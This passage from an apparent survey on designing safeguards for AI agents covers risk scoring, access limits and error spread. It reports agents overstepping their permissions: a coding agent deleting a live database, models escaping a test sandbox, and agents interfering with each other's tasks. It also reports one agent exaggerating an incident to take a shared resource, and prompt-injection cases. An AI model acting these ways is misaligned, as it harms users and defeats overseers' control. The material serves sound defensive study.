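| Delete the only copy of last year's invoices | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Change a setting in the live order system | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The average ranks the setting first because the setting is moderately bad in every respect. The maximum ranks the invoices first because nobody can get them back, and their low scores for secrecy and spread don't affect the maximum. The maximum is better for a worst-case estimate, but it loses some information because an action that scores 1.0 on all three parts ties with one that scores 1.0 on a single part. The designer can break such ties by comparing the other scores.

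The survey then divides how far the system can trust the agent's information and plan by the risk. Depending on the result, the system lets the action run, asks a person or blocks it. One example is a bank transfer prompted by text hidden in an advertisement, with a risk of 1.0 and trust of 0.027, so the system would step in. Another is a phone assistant buying tickets through payment apps, with a risk of 0.9. Shi and colleagues don't show the three scores behind the total in either case, so anyone adopting the rule will have to write their own scale and apply it consistently.

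The risk score deliberately leaves out likelihood. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) instead multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and blast radius. If each step has a probability h of causing harm, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at one in a thousand, this comes to about 10 percent over 100 steps and 63 percent over 1,000. This is a good reason to keep tasks short, but h is hard to estimate because, as the paper acknowledges, harmful actions are rare, past rates are unstable and attackers try to make those rates useless. A designer who guesses h too low could put a catastrophic action at the bottom of the list. It is safer to rank by consequence first and use likelihood, where there is decent evidence for it, to choose between safeguards.

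### Harm that adds up

The maximum rule also scores one action at a time. A single mistaken refund of €500 would score low on almost any scale, but an agent can repeat it thousands of times. *Bounded Agents* (2026) deals with repetition by giving an agent a budget for blast radius. Each resource uses up a fixed share of the budget, which the system deducts before the action runs, so the agent can reach less as the total used grows. If the agent delegates work to another, the second agent inherits the total the first has already used.

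When the harm is lost money, the designer can calculate the total directly. Suppose the refund agent can issue 20 refunds a minute at up to €500 each, and a fault begins in the evening and goes unnoticed for six hours, or 360 minutes.

Exposure = rate × value × time = 20 × €500 × 360 = €3.6 million

That is 7,200 refunds. The number doesn't depend on why the agent went wrong, whether it misread the refund policy or followed instructions in a customer's message.

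The formula leaves out several things that could reduce the loss. The payment account may run out of money first, some of the refunds may be genuine, and some customers may return the money. The shop shouldn't count on customers returning money, but it can check the account balance, which limits the loss as long as the account doesn't refill automatically.

The formula also leaves out things that would make the loss larger. It covers one agent, and a shop running five copies with the same fault would lose money five times as fast. It doesn't include unpaid suppliers, the cost of tracing 7,200 payments or anything the agent does with its other tools. The six hours is an assumption, and it has to cover both noticing the problem and stopping the agent. Among users in the public reports whose awareness was known, 83 percent noticed the harm immediately, but coding agents often work on their users'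 own files, while a refund agent working overnight may have nobody watching.

Finally, rate and time are little help in estimating the harm that a single action can do. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so faster detection would hardly have helped. For the hosting key in the refund agent's table, the exposure is the value of everything the key can delete, and the shop has to assume that it could lose all of it at once.

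## Limiting what a failure can damage

Chemical engineers can limit a leak by changing the shape of the equipment. A slow reaction often takes place in a large pot, which can lose much of its contents through one hole. Kletz suggests using a long thin tube instead. The tube's cross-section limits how fast it can leak, and an operator can stop the leak by closing a valve. In theory, a tube with a bore of 5 centimetres can handle 20,000 tonnes a year, and one with a bore of 1 centimetre can handle 1,000 tonnes. Pushing liquid through a long tube takes pressure, which rules out the design for some processes, although breweries have used tubes 90 metres long for material as thick as porridge.

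Engineers can limit heat in a similar way. If a vessel's contents become dangerous above 120°C, an open bath of boiling water cannot overheat them because it stays at about 100°C, whereas a hot oil bath could if its thermostat failed. The water heats the vessel more slowly, though, and does not limit heat from a reaction inside. Distance also limits effects. Murphy and Ackroyd note that the Flixborough disaster would have been much less severe if the control room had been further from the plant.

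### Six limits, in order of preference

A designer can limit an AI agent in six main ways. The list below starts with limits that need nothing to operate and ends with barriers, roughly following the test for built-in safeguards. The designer moves down the list only for access the agent still needs.

The best limit is to withhold access to any system the task doesn't require. The refund agent, for example, doesn't need a key to the payroll system. The drawback is that people have to do whatever the agent can't, but they can easily see when this happens because the agent stops or asks for help. A failure of the limit is harder to notice, because if the agent finds a payroll key in a file and uses it, the payroll system records an ordinary login. The shop can find such logins by giving each agent its own credential and searching for logins from the agent's machine that use a different one.

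Access can also change during a task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), December 2025), David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer can't pay a refund, so an agent that has just read a customer's email shouldn't be able to pay one either. The refund agent breaks this rule because it both reads messages and sends money. To follow the rule, the shop would have to limit the agent to proposing refunds and have something else pay them.

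Where the agent does need access, the designer can limit it to particular records and actions. Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* gives the example of a rule that allows only one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. The rule holds whatever has misled the agent, so the shop can calculate the most it could lose on any order. But a customer who is also owed compensation for a late delivery will have to wait for a person to handle it. Refused requests reveal permissions that are too narrow, but permissions that are too broad cause no refusals, so the shop has to find them by comparing what the agent is allowed to do with what it has done in the past month.

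A credential can also expire when the task should be over, so that a key forgotten in a file soon becomes useless. Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS case, has a connection for AI tools that uses short-lived tokens and, according to Abdelwahab, leaves none on the user's disk. However, a long task may lose access halfway through and be left unfinished. The shop can check this limit by trying an old key, which should no longer work. Expiry achieves little if the agent can renew its own key, and an agent can delete a database before even a ten-minute key expires.

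Caps on amounts and rates limit harm that builds up, but their wording matters. The sample policy in Brooker's post limits each refund to less than 500 but doesn't limit the number of refunds, so it would hardly reduce the €3.6 million that the refund agent could lose in six hours. A cap of €5,000 a day would reduce the loss to €5,000, or to €10,000 if the fault ran past midnight and the cap reset. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period would prevent that doubling. On unusual days, such as during a product recall, customers who are owed money would have to wait until someone raised the cap. Reaching the cap is a useful warning, but a slow fault that stays just under it gives no warning and could cost the shop about €150,000 in a month.

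The designer can divide the work among separate environments, each with its own credentials, so that an agent in the test system cannot touch the live one. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) describes an incident at Cline, a coding-tool project, where an agent that only sorted incoming issue reports shared credentials with the release system. After a prompt injection compromised the agent, someone published an unauthorised package, which affected a tool with millions of users. Separation means maintaining two systems, and tests become less realistic as the differences between them grow. The separation can also fail unnoticed for months, until an action in one system reaches the other. A team can find out sooner by trying the test system's credentials on the live system, which should refuse them.

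The designer should wait until then to enclose what remains. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) proposes nested barriers: a sandbox around the running program, then limits on files, network connections, request rate, and spending. Each layer can follow its own policy, and the outermost one marks the risk the organisation is prepared to accept. Huang and Zhou did not test whether this design pattern reduces damage. They acknowledge that tighter containment makes the agent less capable, and they consider the central challenge to be finding the tightest sandbox in which it can still do its job.

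Enclosure comes last because it does not protect whatever is inside. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that deleted project files within a sandbox or leaked credentials that users had shared with the sandbox. Models can also escape. Kanchi cites OpenAI's July 2026 report that models had escaped an isolated test environment and accessed the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An escape may not appear in the sandbox's own records, so the designer also needs records from the systems outside it.

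### The PocketOS deletion

On the afternoon of Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database using a token it had found, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* by the company's founder, Crane. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane calls the most capable model in the industry. Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both prohibited destructive actions that nobody had asked for. The agent deleted the storage volume anyway, with a single request to Railway that needed no confirmation.

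On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but teams that set up a separate test environment usually also assume that actions taken there won't affect anything outside it.

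PocketOS's backups were in the same volume as its data, which Crane described as "a copy in the same blast radius as the original". Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes the backups stored in it.

Crane wrote this account before the data was recovered. It had more than 6.8 million views by the time the ABC News article *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported the recovery. Crane announced on Sunday that the data was safe. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that his team restored it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane.

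The two companies' accounts differ on some points. Crane complained that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says that Railway also offered narrower ones. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where the holder can act, and Crane also wanted limits on what the holder can do there. Abdelwahab also says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies off-site. Whichever copy Railway used, the deletion had not destroyed it, and PocketOS could not restore it without Railway's help.

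Another Railway customer could not count on the recovery that PocketOS had received. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a children's science education business asked for the same help. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios". PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume, which Railway guards against, whereas this customer had lost data through a command inside the database. A company should therefore keep a copy that the agent cannot destroy and practise restoring from it without outside help.

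The table applies the six limits to the case.

| Limit | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Withhold access | Yes, if no file within the agent's reach had contained the token |
| Narrow it | Uncertain. A token for the live project alone might still have been able to delete its volume |
| Make it expire | Yes, if the token had expired once the work on web domains was finished |
| Cap amounts and rates | No, because one request was enough |
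| Separate environments | Yes, if no credential had worked in both. PocketOS had a test environment, but the token covered everything |
| Enclose the agent | Yes, if the sandbox had blocked requests to Railway, which the task may have needed |

### Permissions broader than the assignment

PocketOS never meant its agent to have that token, but many companies deliberately give agents broad access because they grant permissions by role and assign work by task. An incident coordinator's account may cover a whole queue of security incidents even when the coordinator is handling only one. Kanchi's study, published in November 2026, tested what agents do with permissions they don't need.

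Each trial gave two copies of the same model access to one simulated system. In the first setting, each agent had to get its own software release through a shared testing service before a deadline. Each agent had a written assignment naming its release, but its account could also cancel or restart the other agent's work. A fixed program checked the logs for "crossings", meaning permitted actions that changed something assigned to the other agent.

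Kanchi varied three things: whether the reward was competitive, whether the options shown to the agent included an action against the other agent, and whether they stated what that action would achieve. With a fully competitive reward, an agent received

R = 50 + (own score − other's score) / 2

An agent with a score of 0 whose rival had 100 would therefore receive nothing. If it cancelled the rival's work and brought the rival's score to 0, it would receive 50. Nobody told the agents to interfere with each other.

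The table gives the number of trials with a crossing, out of 52 for each combination.

| Reward | Action against the other agent | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed with its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

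The agents held the same tools and permissions throughout, so the large differences came from what the harness displayed and rewarded. A designer can easily avoid listing other agents' resources as options or rewarding one agent for beating another. These changes make crossings less likely but do not limit them, because the agents still have permission. In a smaller test in the second setting, GLM-5 crossed in 1 of 10 trials even though the action was not listed.

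The second setting tested whether blocking crossings also prevented harm. Two agents each had to resolve a security incident before a deadline, and they shared a single slot for urgent cases. Kanchi arranged the schedule so that both could finish on time, so any missed deadline was avoidable. One defence was a fixed rule that refused any action on a resource not assigned to the agent. The other was a smaller model that judged each action before it ran. Each tested model ran 40 trials without a defence and 40 with each of the two defences.

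Without a defence, agents crossed in 27 trials with Sonnet 4.5, 24 with DeepSeek and 3 with GLM-5, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15, 14 and 0 trials respectively. Both defences stopped every crossing, though the fixed rule was bound to, since it refused exactly what the study counted as a crossing. The effect on harm is more informative, with missed deadlines falling to zero under the rule and to one under the judging model. Under the rule, both agents also completed their tasks in all 40 trials, compared with 16 for Sonnet 4.5 and 21 for DeepSeek without a defence.

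Such limits did not prevent the one remaining missed deadline. An agent could exaggerate the severity of an incident and take the urgent slot from the other agent without breaking any limit, because the incident was its own. Agents did this in a handful of the defended trials, and in one of them the other agent ran out of time. The refund agent could similarly record an undamaged parcel as damaged so that a refund passes the shop's rules. Kanchi therefore recommends checking what agents report about their own work as well as limiting what they can reach.

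The fixed rule required no extra model calls, while the judging model added 10 to 30 per trial, each taking a little under a second. But the rule depends on an accurate record of who is responsible for what. In the simulation, that record was simple and never changed. In a real company, someone would have to update it whenever work changed hands, or the rule would start blocking the right agent and admitting the wrong one.

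### Telling a permission checker what is allowed

Many coding tools now use a second model, called a permission checker, to approve or block an agent's actions in place of the user. The checker often has to infer what the user allows from the request alone. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested how much this matters in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each product's agent carried out 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. An answer key defined what the agent was allowed to change in each task.

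The checkers approved most of the actions that the answer key prohibited: 13 of 24 in Claude Code, 28 of 35 in Qwen Code and 78 of 84 in Codex. They also blocked 10 to 37 percent of the permitted ones. However, 132 of the 143 prohibited actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own files, which no checker could have known from the request.

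More capable checking models did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues gave Codex a stronger checking model, it approved 82 of the 84 prohibited actions, compared with 77 for the usual model. Claude Code's errors fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer every case that reached the second stage of checking, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

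Yang and colleagues then added one statement of scope to each request. For the file task, the statement allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to Alex and were part of one named component. The checkers judged the same actions again, with and without the statement.

| Checker | Prohibited actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
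|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the checkers became safer and less obstructive. Some of the remaining errors have identifiable causes. Codex's checker rates how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one run it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. Other checkers' input included a command to cancel a job by its number but not the earlier output that showed whose job it was. In one test run on several models, all given the scope statement, adding that output cut the share of wrongly approved cancellations from 60 to 4 percent.

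Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed a prohibited action in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 percent for Claude Code, from 34 to 99 for Codex and from 21 to 49 for Qwen Code.

These results are close to a best case. The scope statements came from the answer key, so they left nothing out, whereas a person writing one at work will forget things. Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken statements, or attackers who adapt to the checker. But a condition such as "files belonging to Alex" is also precise enough for the storage system to enforce. Where the system can do so, the team no longer depends on the checker for that rule.

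### Limits outside the model or training inside it

Brooker thinks the right way to control an agent is to put it in a "box" of exact limits that ordinary software enforces outside the agent. The agent runs in an isolated environment whose only opening is a gateway that controls which tools it can use and how. He argues that people value agents for their flexibility, and that safety measures inside the agent have to reduce that flexibility to guarantee anything. Limits outside the agent bound what it can do but leave it free to find its own way to a goal. He accepts that training and careful prompts make agents more successful and cheaper to run, but considers them insufficient for safety. Brooker works on such products at Amazon Web Services and uses them as his examples, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

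The NCSC reaches the same conclusion in its advice on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. In an older attack, SQL injection, a database runs an attacker's data as a command. Developers can prevent this because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model can't, since it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and says prompt injection may never be fully prevented. Designers should assume that an attacker could use every tool the agent has, and constrain those tools with safeguards that don't rely on a model. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may not suit a language model.

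Kanchi starts from the opposite position, that an agent should keep to its assignment even when nothing prevents it from straying. No organisation can rewrite its access policies for every task. Human engineers can work with broad permissions because they know not to restart another team's service without asking. Training could also address harms that no limit on resources would prevent, such as an agent exaggerating an incident's severity.

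Some evidence suggests that models can behave this way. In Kanchi's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never crossed in a combined 100 trials, although crossing would have been advantageous. In Yang and colleagues' reruns, agents that knew the scope always kept to it.

The reasons the newer Claude models gave for refusing are less reassuring. About 88 percent of their refusals mentioned harm or fairness, and only about 28 percent mentioned whose work it was. A model that holds back because an action would hurt someone may go ahead when it wrongly believes the action is harmless. By its own account, PocketOS's agent made that mistake. The samples are also small, and zero crossings in a group of 10 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 26 percent. Opus 5.5 may also have behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested.

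Kanchi ultimately agrees with Brooker that, for now, enforcement has to happen below the model. This is the safer choice for anyone designing a deployment today, because training can make harmful attempts rarer, but only limits outside the model cap the damage one attempt can do.

### Limits that people switch off

The main objection to tight limits is that they block legitimate work, so users turn them off. Zhong and colleagues' study of 290 public reports supports this. Weaknesses in the harness contributed to the problem in 218 of the reports. These included 147 in which a guardrail failed and 130 in which a fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task, with some reports in both groups.

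In 41 reports, sandboxes were a poor fit for the work because they stopped agents from running tests, building software or using graphics processors. When a command fails inside a sandbox, some tools offer to run it again outside, and after enough of these offers, users disable the sandbox. The products also make it easy to work without a sandbox. Of the six major coding tools that Zhong and colleagues compared, three used a sandbox only if the user turned it on, two used one by default but could fall back to running without it, and one had none.

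Approval prompts wear people down in a similar way. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In another 31, the prompt gave the user too little information because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files.

People rarely post about a deletion that didn't happen, so the reports cannot show how often limits worked. That makes them weak evidence against limits in general, though they are good evidence that users abandon limits that fit badly. How badly a limit fits also depends on its type. The refund agent doesn't need access to the payroll, so withholding it doesn't interfere with the agent's work. A coding agent needs files from all over the computer, so a sandbox will repeatedly block it. This is another reason to withhold and narrow access before enclosing the agent in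 a sandbox.

Limits also don't always slow the work. In Kanchi's incident queue, the fixed rule increased the number of completed tasks, though neither agent ever needed the other's incident to do its job. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a clear scope reduced wrongful blocks, which suggests that vague requests, rather than strictness, caused many of them.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that nobody can write a complete policy before the work starts, because agents' needs depend on the task. Their filesystem, YoloFS, therefore asks the user when an agent first tries to open a file the existing rules don't cover, and can remember the answer. With this and YoloFS's other features, agents kept their usual 99 percent success rate on 112 routine tasks while interrupting the user less often. The approach still relies on the user to answer sensibly.

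Designers can also make a limit easy to loosen partly, so that nobody has to remove it entirely. One Cursor user in the study turned off delete protection so that an agent could delete some duplicate files. The protection was still off when the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. A one-hour exception for the duplicates would have allowed the cleanup and kept the rest of the project protected.

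## Stopping one failure from causing others

Limits on an agent reduce the damage it does directly, but its failure can still cause other failures. Chemical engineers guard against this partly through layout. They leave space between units so that a fire in one doesn't heat the next, and they keep occupied buildings away from equipment that could explode.

At Flixborough the control room stood close enough for the explosion to destroy it. Turney puts the blast at 15 to 45 tonnes of TNT equivalent. Nobody can fully reconstruct the plant's last 90 minutes, because the control room was lost and nearly everyone running the plant died. HSE lists the position of occupied buildings and the structure of the control room among the failings, and notes that the designers had not considered a sudden major disaster. Placing the control room farther away might have saved many of the 18 workers who died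 in it, though it would not have prevented the leak or the explosion. The court of inquiry made recommendations on where to put control rooms and how to design them, according to a 1975 parliamentary answer in Hansard's *chemical works controls*.

Software has no direct equivalent of distance, since an agent can reach any connected system immediately. The designer has to separate agents by choosing what connects them.

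### Three routes of spread

Suppose the shop adds two agents alongside the refund agent. One reads couriers' reports and summarises what happened to each parcel, and the other orders replacement stock.

A failure can spread through the messages agents send each other. If the courier agent reports a late parcel as lost, the refund agent may pay the customer and the stock agent may order a replacement. A failure can also spread through a shared system. If the stock agent gets stuck in a loop and fills a queue that all three agents use, refunds stop even though no agent has passed on a false claim. PocketOS lost its backups this way because they were on the same volume as the data.

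Agents can also fail together from a common cause, without affecting one another. If all three run on the same model and it misreads a date format, they will make the same mistake. Comparing their messages won't reveal it, because the messages will agree.

A common cause, such as an error in shared input, can do much more harm than an error that one agent passes to others in a message. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents questions that required facts from several documents, and planted errors in what the agents read. The teams' average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error went to one agent, and by 16 to 27 points when it was in the input that the agents shared.

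### How an error spreads through messages

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a false claim spreads through a team that works in rounds. In each round, an agent reads the output of certain other agents, its neighbours. Each neighbour that holds the claim gets one chance to pass it on, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

f_i(t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − β · s_j(t))

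Here i is the agent, t is the round, and j stands for each neighbour in turn. The probability that neighbour j holds the claim is s_j(t), and β is the probability that a neighbour holding the claim passes it on in one round. The bracket is the probability that neighbour j does not pass it on. The symbol ∏ means multiplying the brackets for all the neighbours, which gives the probability that none passes it on. Subtracting that from 1 gives the probability that at least one does.

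Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 for teams in which every agent reads every other. The table applies this estimate to an agent that doesn't yet hold the claim.

| Neighbours certain to hold the claim | Probability that none passes it on | Probability that the agent adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.63 | 37% |
| Two | 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.40 | 60% |
| Three | 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.25 | 75% |

Each extra neighbour that holds the claim raises the agent's chance of adopting it, but by less than the one before. A neighbour that only might hold the claim raises the chance by less than one that certainly does. If two neighbours each have a 50 percent chance of holding the claim, the agent has a 34 percent chance of adopting it.

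The model then updates the agent's own probability of holding the claim:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · f_i(t)

δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim during a round, whether through forgetting, correction or an outside check. The first part of the sum covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers an agent that has just adopted it. With three erring neighbours and the estimated δ of 0.025, the agent's probability rises from 75 percent after one round to 92 percent after two.

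The formula assumes that neighbours act independently, which may be wrong if they all copied the claim from the same place. The estimates also come only from teams of five agents passing around a meaningless codeword, with 20 trials per arrangement. An agent counted as holding the codeword if its output contained it, so β here measures how readily agents copy text. A false claim that agents could question may spread more slowly.

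Xie and colleagues also derive a warning sign, which they describe as a heuristic. A claim tends to grow at first if β · ρ(A) is greater than δ, where ρ(A) is a number calculated from the map of which agents read which. For five agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 4, so the product is 1.48, far above δ. For a one-way chain, ρ(A) is 0 because no agent's output comes back to it, so the test predicts no growth. Yet the codeword reached 92 percent of the agents in the chain, so passing this test doesn't show that a chain is safe.

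In a more realistic experiment, the first agent received a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. The experiment used six common software frameworks to build teams of three or four agents.

| Arrangement | Agents relying on the notice at the end | How it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, where each agent passes work to the next | 89% in one framework, 100% in the other | One agent at a time |
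| Hub, where a central agent directs the workers | 100% in both | Suddenly, once the hub adopted it |
| Mesh, where every agent sees the whole conversation | 100% in both | Almost at once, within three steps |

Some of these teams included a reviewer, but the reviewer did not reliably stop the notice. Where an error started mattered more in the hub arrangement. An error that began at the hub reached every agent, but one that began with a worker reached only 10 percent of agents in one framework and 16 percent in the other.

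### Whether chains amplify errors or correct them

Other researchers have found that chains reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They scored the 1,250 responses for unsupported claims on a scale from 0 to 1. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Agents corrected 35 percent of the claims tracked from one agent to the next, weakened 19 percent and made 7 percent worse. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents also removed or spoiled some true claims.

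The order of the models may explain part of the improvement. Each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. Llama may make fewer unsupported claims. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains ending with Llama scored 0.263 to 0.271, compared with 0.326 to 0.338 for chains ending with GPT-5.3. But GPT-5.3 did better at the end of a chain than at the start, where it averaged 0.418, so later agents probably did correct some errors.

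*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. It reports error amplification factors of 17.2 when agents worked independently, 7.8 when they debated as peers, and 4.4 when a central agent coordinated them. These factors estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, based on counts of tokens, the pieces of text that models process. They don't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible for teams of up to four. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that *n* agents working separately can be at most *n* times as likely to fail as one.

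The rate of failed tasks rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, independent agents completed 37 percent of tasks, centrally coordinated teams 46 percent and single agents 47 percent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification factor did not significantly predict success. The harness also joined the independent agents' outputs without a vote, so the result is weak evidence about systems that compare several answers.

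The studies' results differ largely because the researchers planted different errors and counted different things. Xie and colleagues put a notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions, which agents normally follow, and the agents had no obvious way to check it. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents wrote about well-known topics and could see the original question, so a later model could recognise a mistake from its own training.

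Xie and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. When they inserted plainly worded false claims into messages during ordinary tasks, the claims rarely reached the final result, except in one setting, where they did in 47 percent of runs. Claims disguised to look authoritative usually got through. Later agents in a chain probably correct the errors they can recognise and pass on the rest. The shop's agents might correct a false statement about consumer law, but they would have no reason to doubt a false report that a parcel was lost.

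### When agents fail together

Having several agents do the same work helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding agents, using various models and three programming languages, wrote versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran each of the 48 working versions on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would have been expected if the failures had been independent. Versions by different agents in different languages shared faults, many of which came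 from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Rewriting those parts might have helped more than adding another model.

Voting still helped considerably. On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 131. In 68 percent of the possible groups of three, the vote never failed. But if versions with that average failure rate had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed on fewer than one input in a million. Almost all the remaining failures therefore came from shared faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result from Nogueira and colleagues, who tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five models' programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

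Copies of one model are even less useful as a check on each other. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent agents:

Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) · r)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 between them are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, so their agreement may provide little more evidence than one agent.

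Using models from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Overlapping training text may explain part of the correlation. The two forecasting studies measured errors differently, so their results don't show that mixing suppliers is worse than using one model.

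### Designing against spread

The simplest way to prevent an error from spreading between agents is to use fewer agents. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents did about as well as single agents on average across all tasks and arrangements. Central coordination improved results by 81 percent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every team arrangement did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. The shop should therefore ask whether it needs three agents. The drawback of merging them is that one agent would then hold all the credentials that the three held separately.

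Where agents do pass work to each other, the designer can check claims at the handover. Xie and colleagues' remedy splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It lets through claims that the record supports and sends back those it contradicts for rewriting. Depending on the setting, it either labels unknown claims as uncertain or checks them against outside evidence. The table compares this remedy with an agent reviewing its own output and with a guardrail that screens whole messages. The results are averages over plain and disguised false claims.

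| Method | Runs with no false claim in the result | Runs that also gave a usable result | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Whole-message guardrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Claim checks, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim checks, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim checks, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

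The whole-message guardrail kept out many false claims, but mostly because it prevented the team from finishing. Checking individual claims let the rest of the work continue. The check also has to be able to block messages. When Xie and colleagues removed the blocking step but left detection running, only 3 percent of runs avoided the false claim, about the same as with no protection.

The strict setting used almost three times as many tokens as the fast one for a small further gain. The balanced and strict settings also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so a company without a good record to check against should expect worse results from them. The shop can check against the courier's system, where ordinary software can look up a parcel number before the refund agent acts on a report that the parcel is lost.

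Checking every handover may take too many resources, so the designer has to decide which ones matter most. Yu and colleagues' method, REPA, runs the same task with and without a planted error and measures how much each agent's input and output change. It then estimates how errors from earlier agents change an agent's input, and how that changes its output. It predicts the effect on the final output by combining these estimates in the order the agents work.

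The predictions had a mean rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. A regression directly from the planted error to the final output reached 0.47. REPA ranks how strongly errors change the output but doesn't give the probability of a wrong answer. Its correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas, so designers should test it on their own tasks first. Giving retrieved evidence only to the agent that REPA selected used 55 to 60 percent of the tokens needed to give it to every agent. Accuracy was 4 points higher on one model, 2 points lower on another, and lower still on the third.

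Later agents should also have sources that don't depend on earlier agents. The refund agent, for example, could see the courier's original report as well as the summary. Two agents that read the same faulty database don't have independent sources, however many messages they exchange, and Yu and colleagues' results with shared input show how much that can matter. Adding an independent source means processing more text, maintaining the second source, and having a person or rule to settle disagreements.

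Separate credentials and queues help stop failures from spreading through shared systems. If each agent has its own credential, the shop can revoke the stock agent's credential without stopping refunds. If each has its own queue, a stuck agent can delay only its own work. In Kanchi's simulation, agents harmed each other by taking a shared slot for urgent cases, and giving each agent its own slot would have removed that conflict. However, separation gives the shop more credentials to manage and leaves capacity idle when one queue is empty and another is full.

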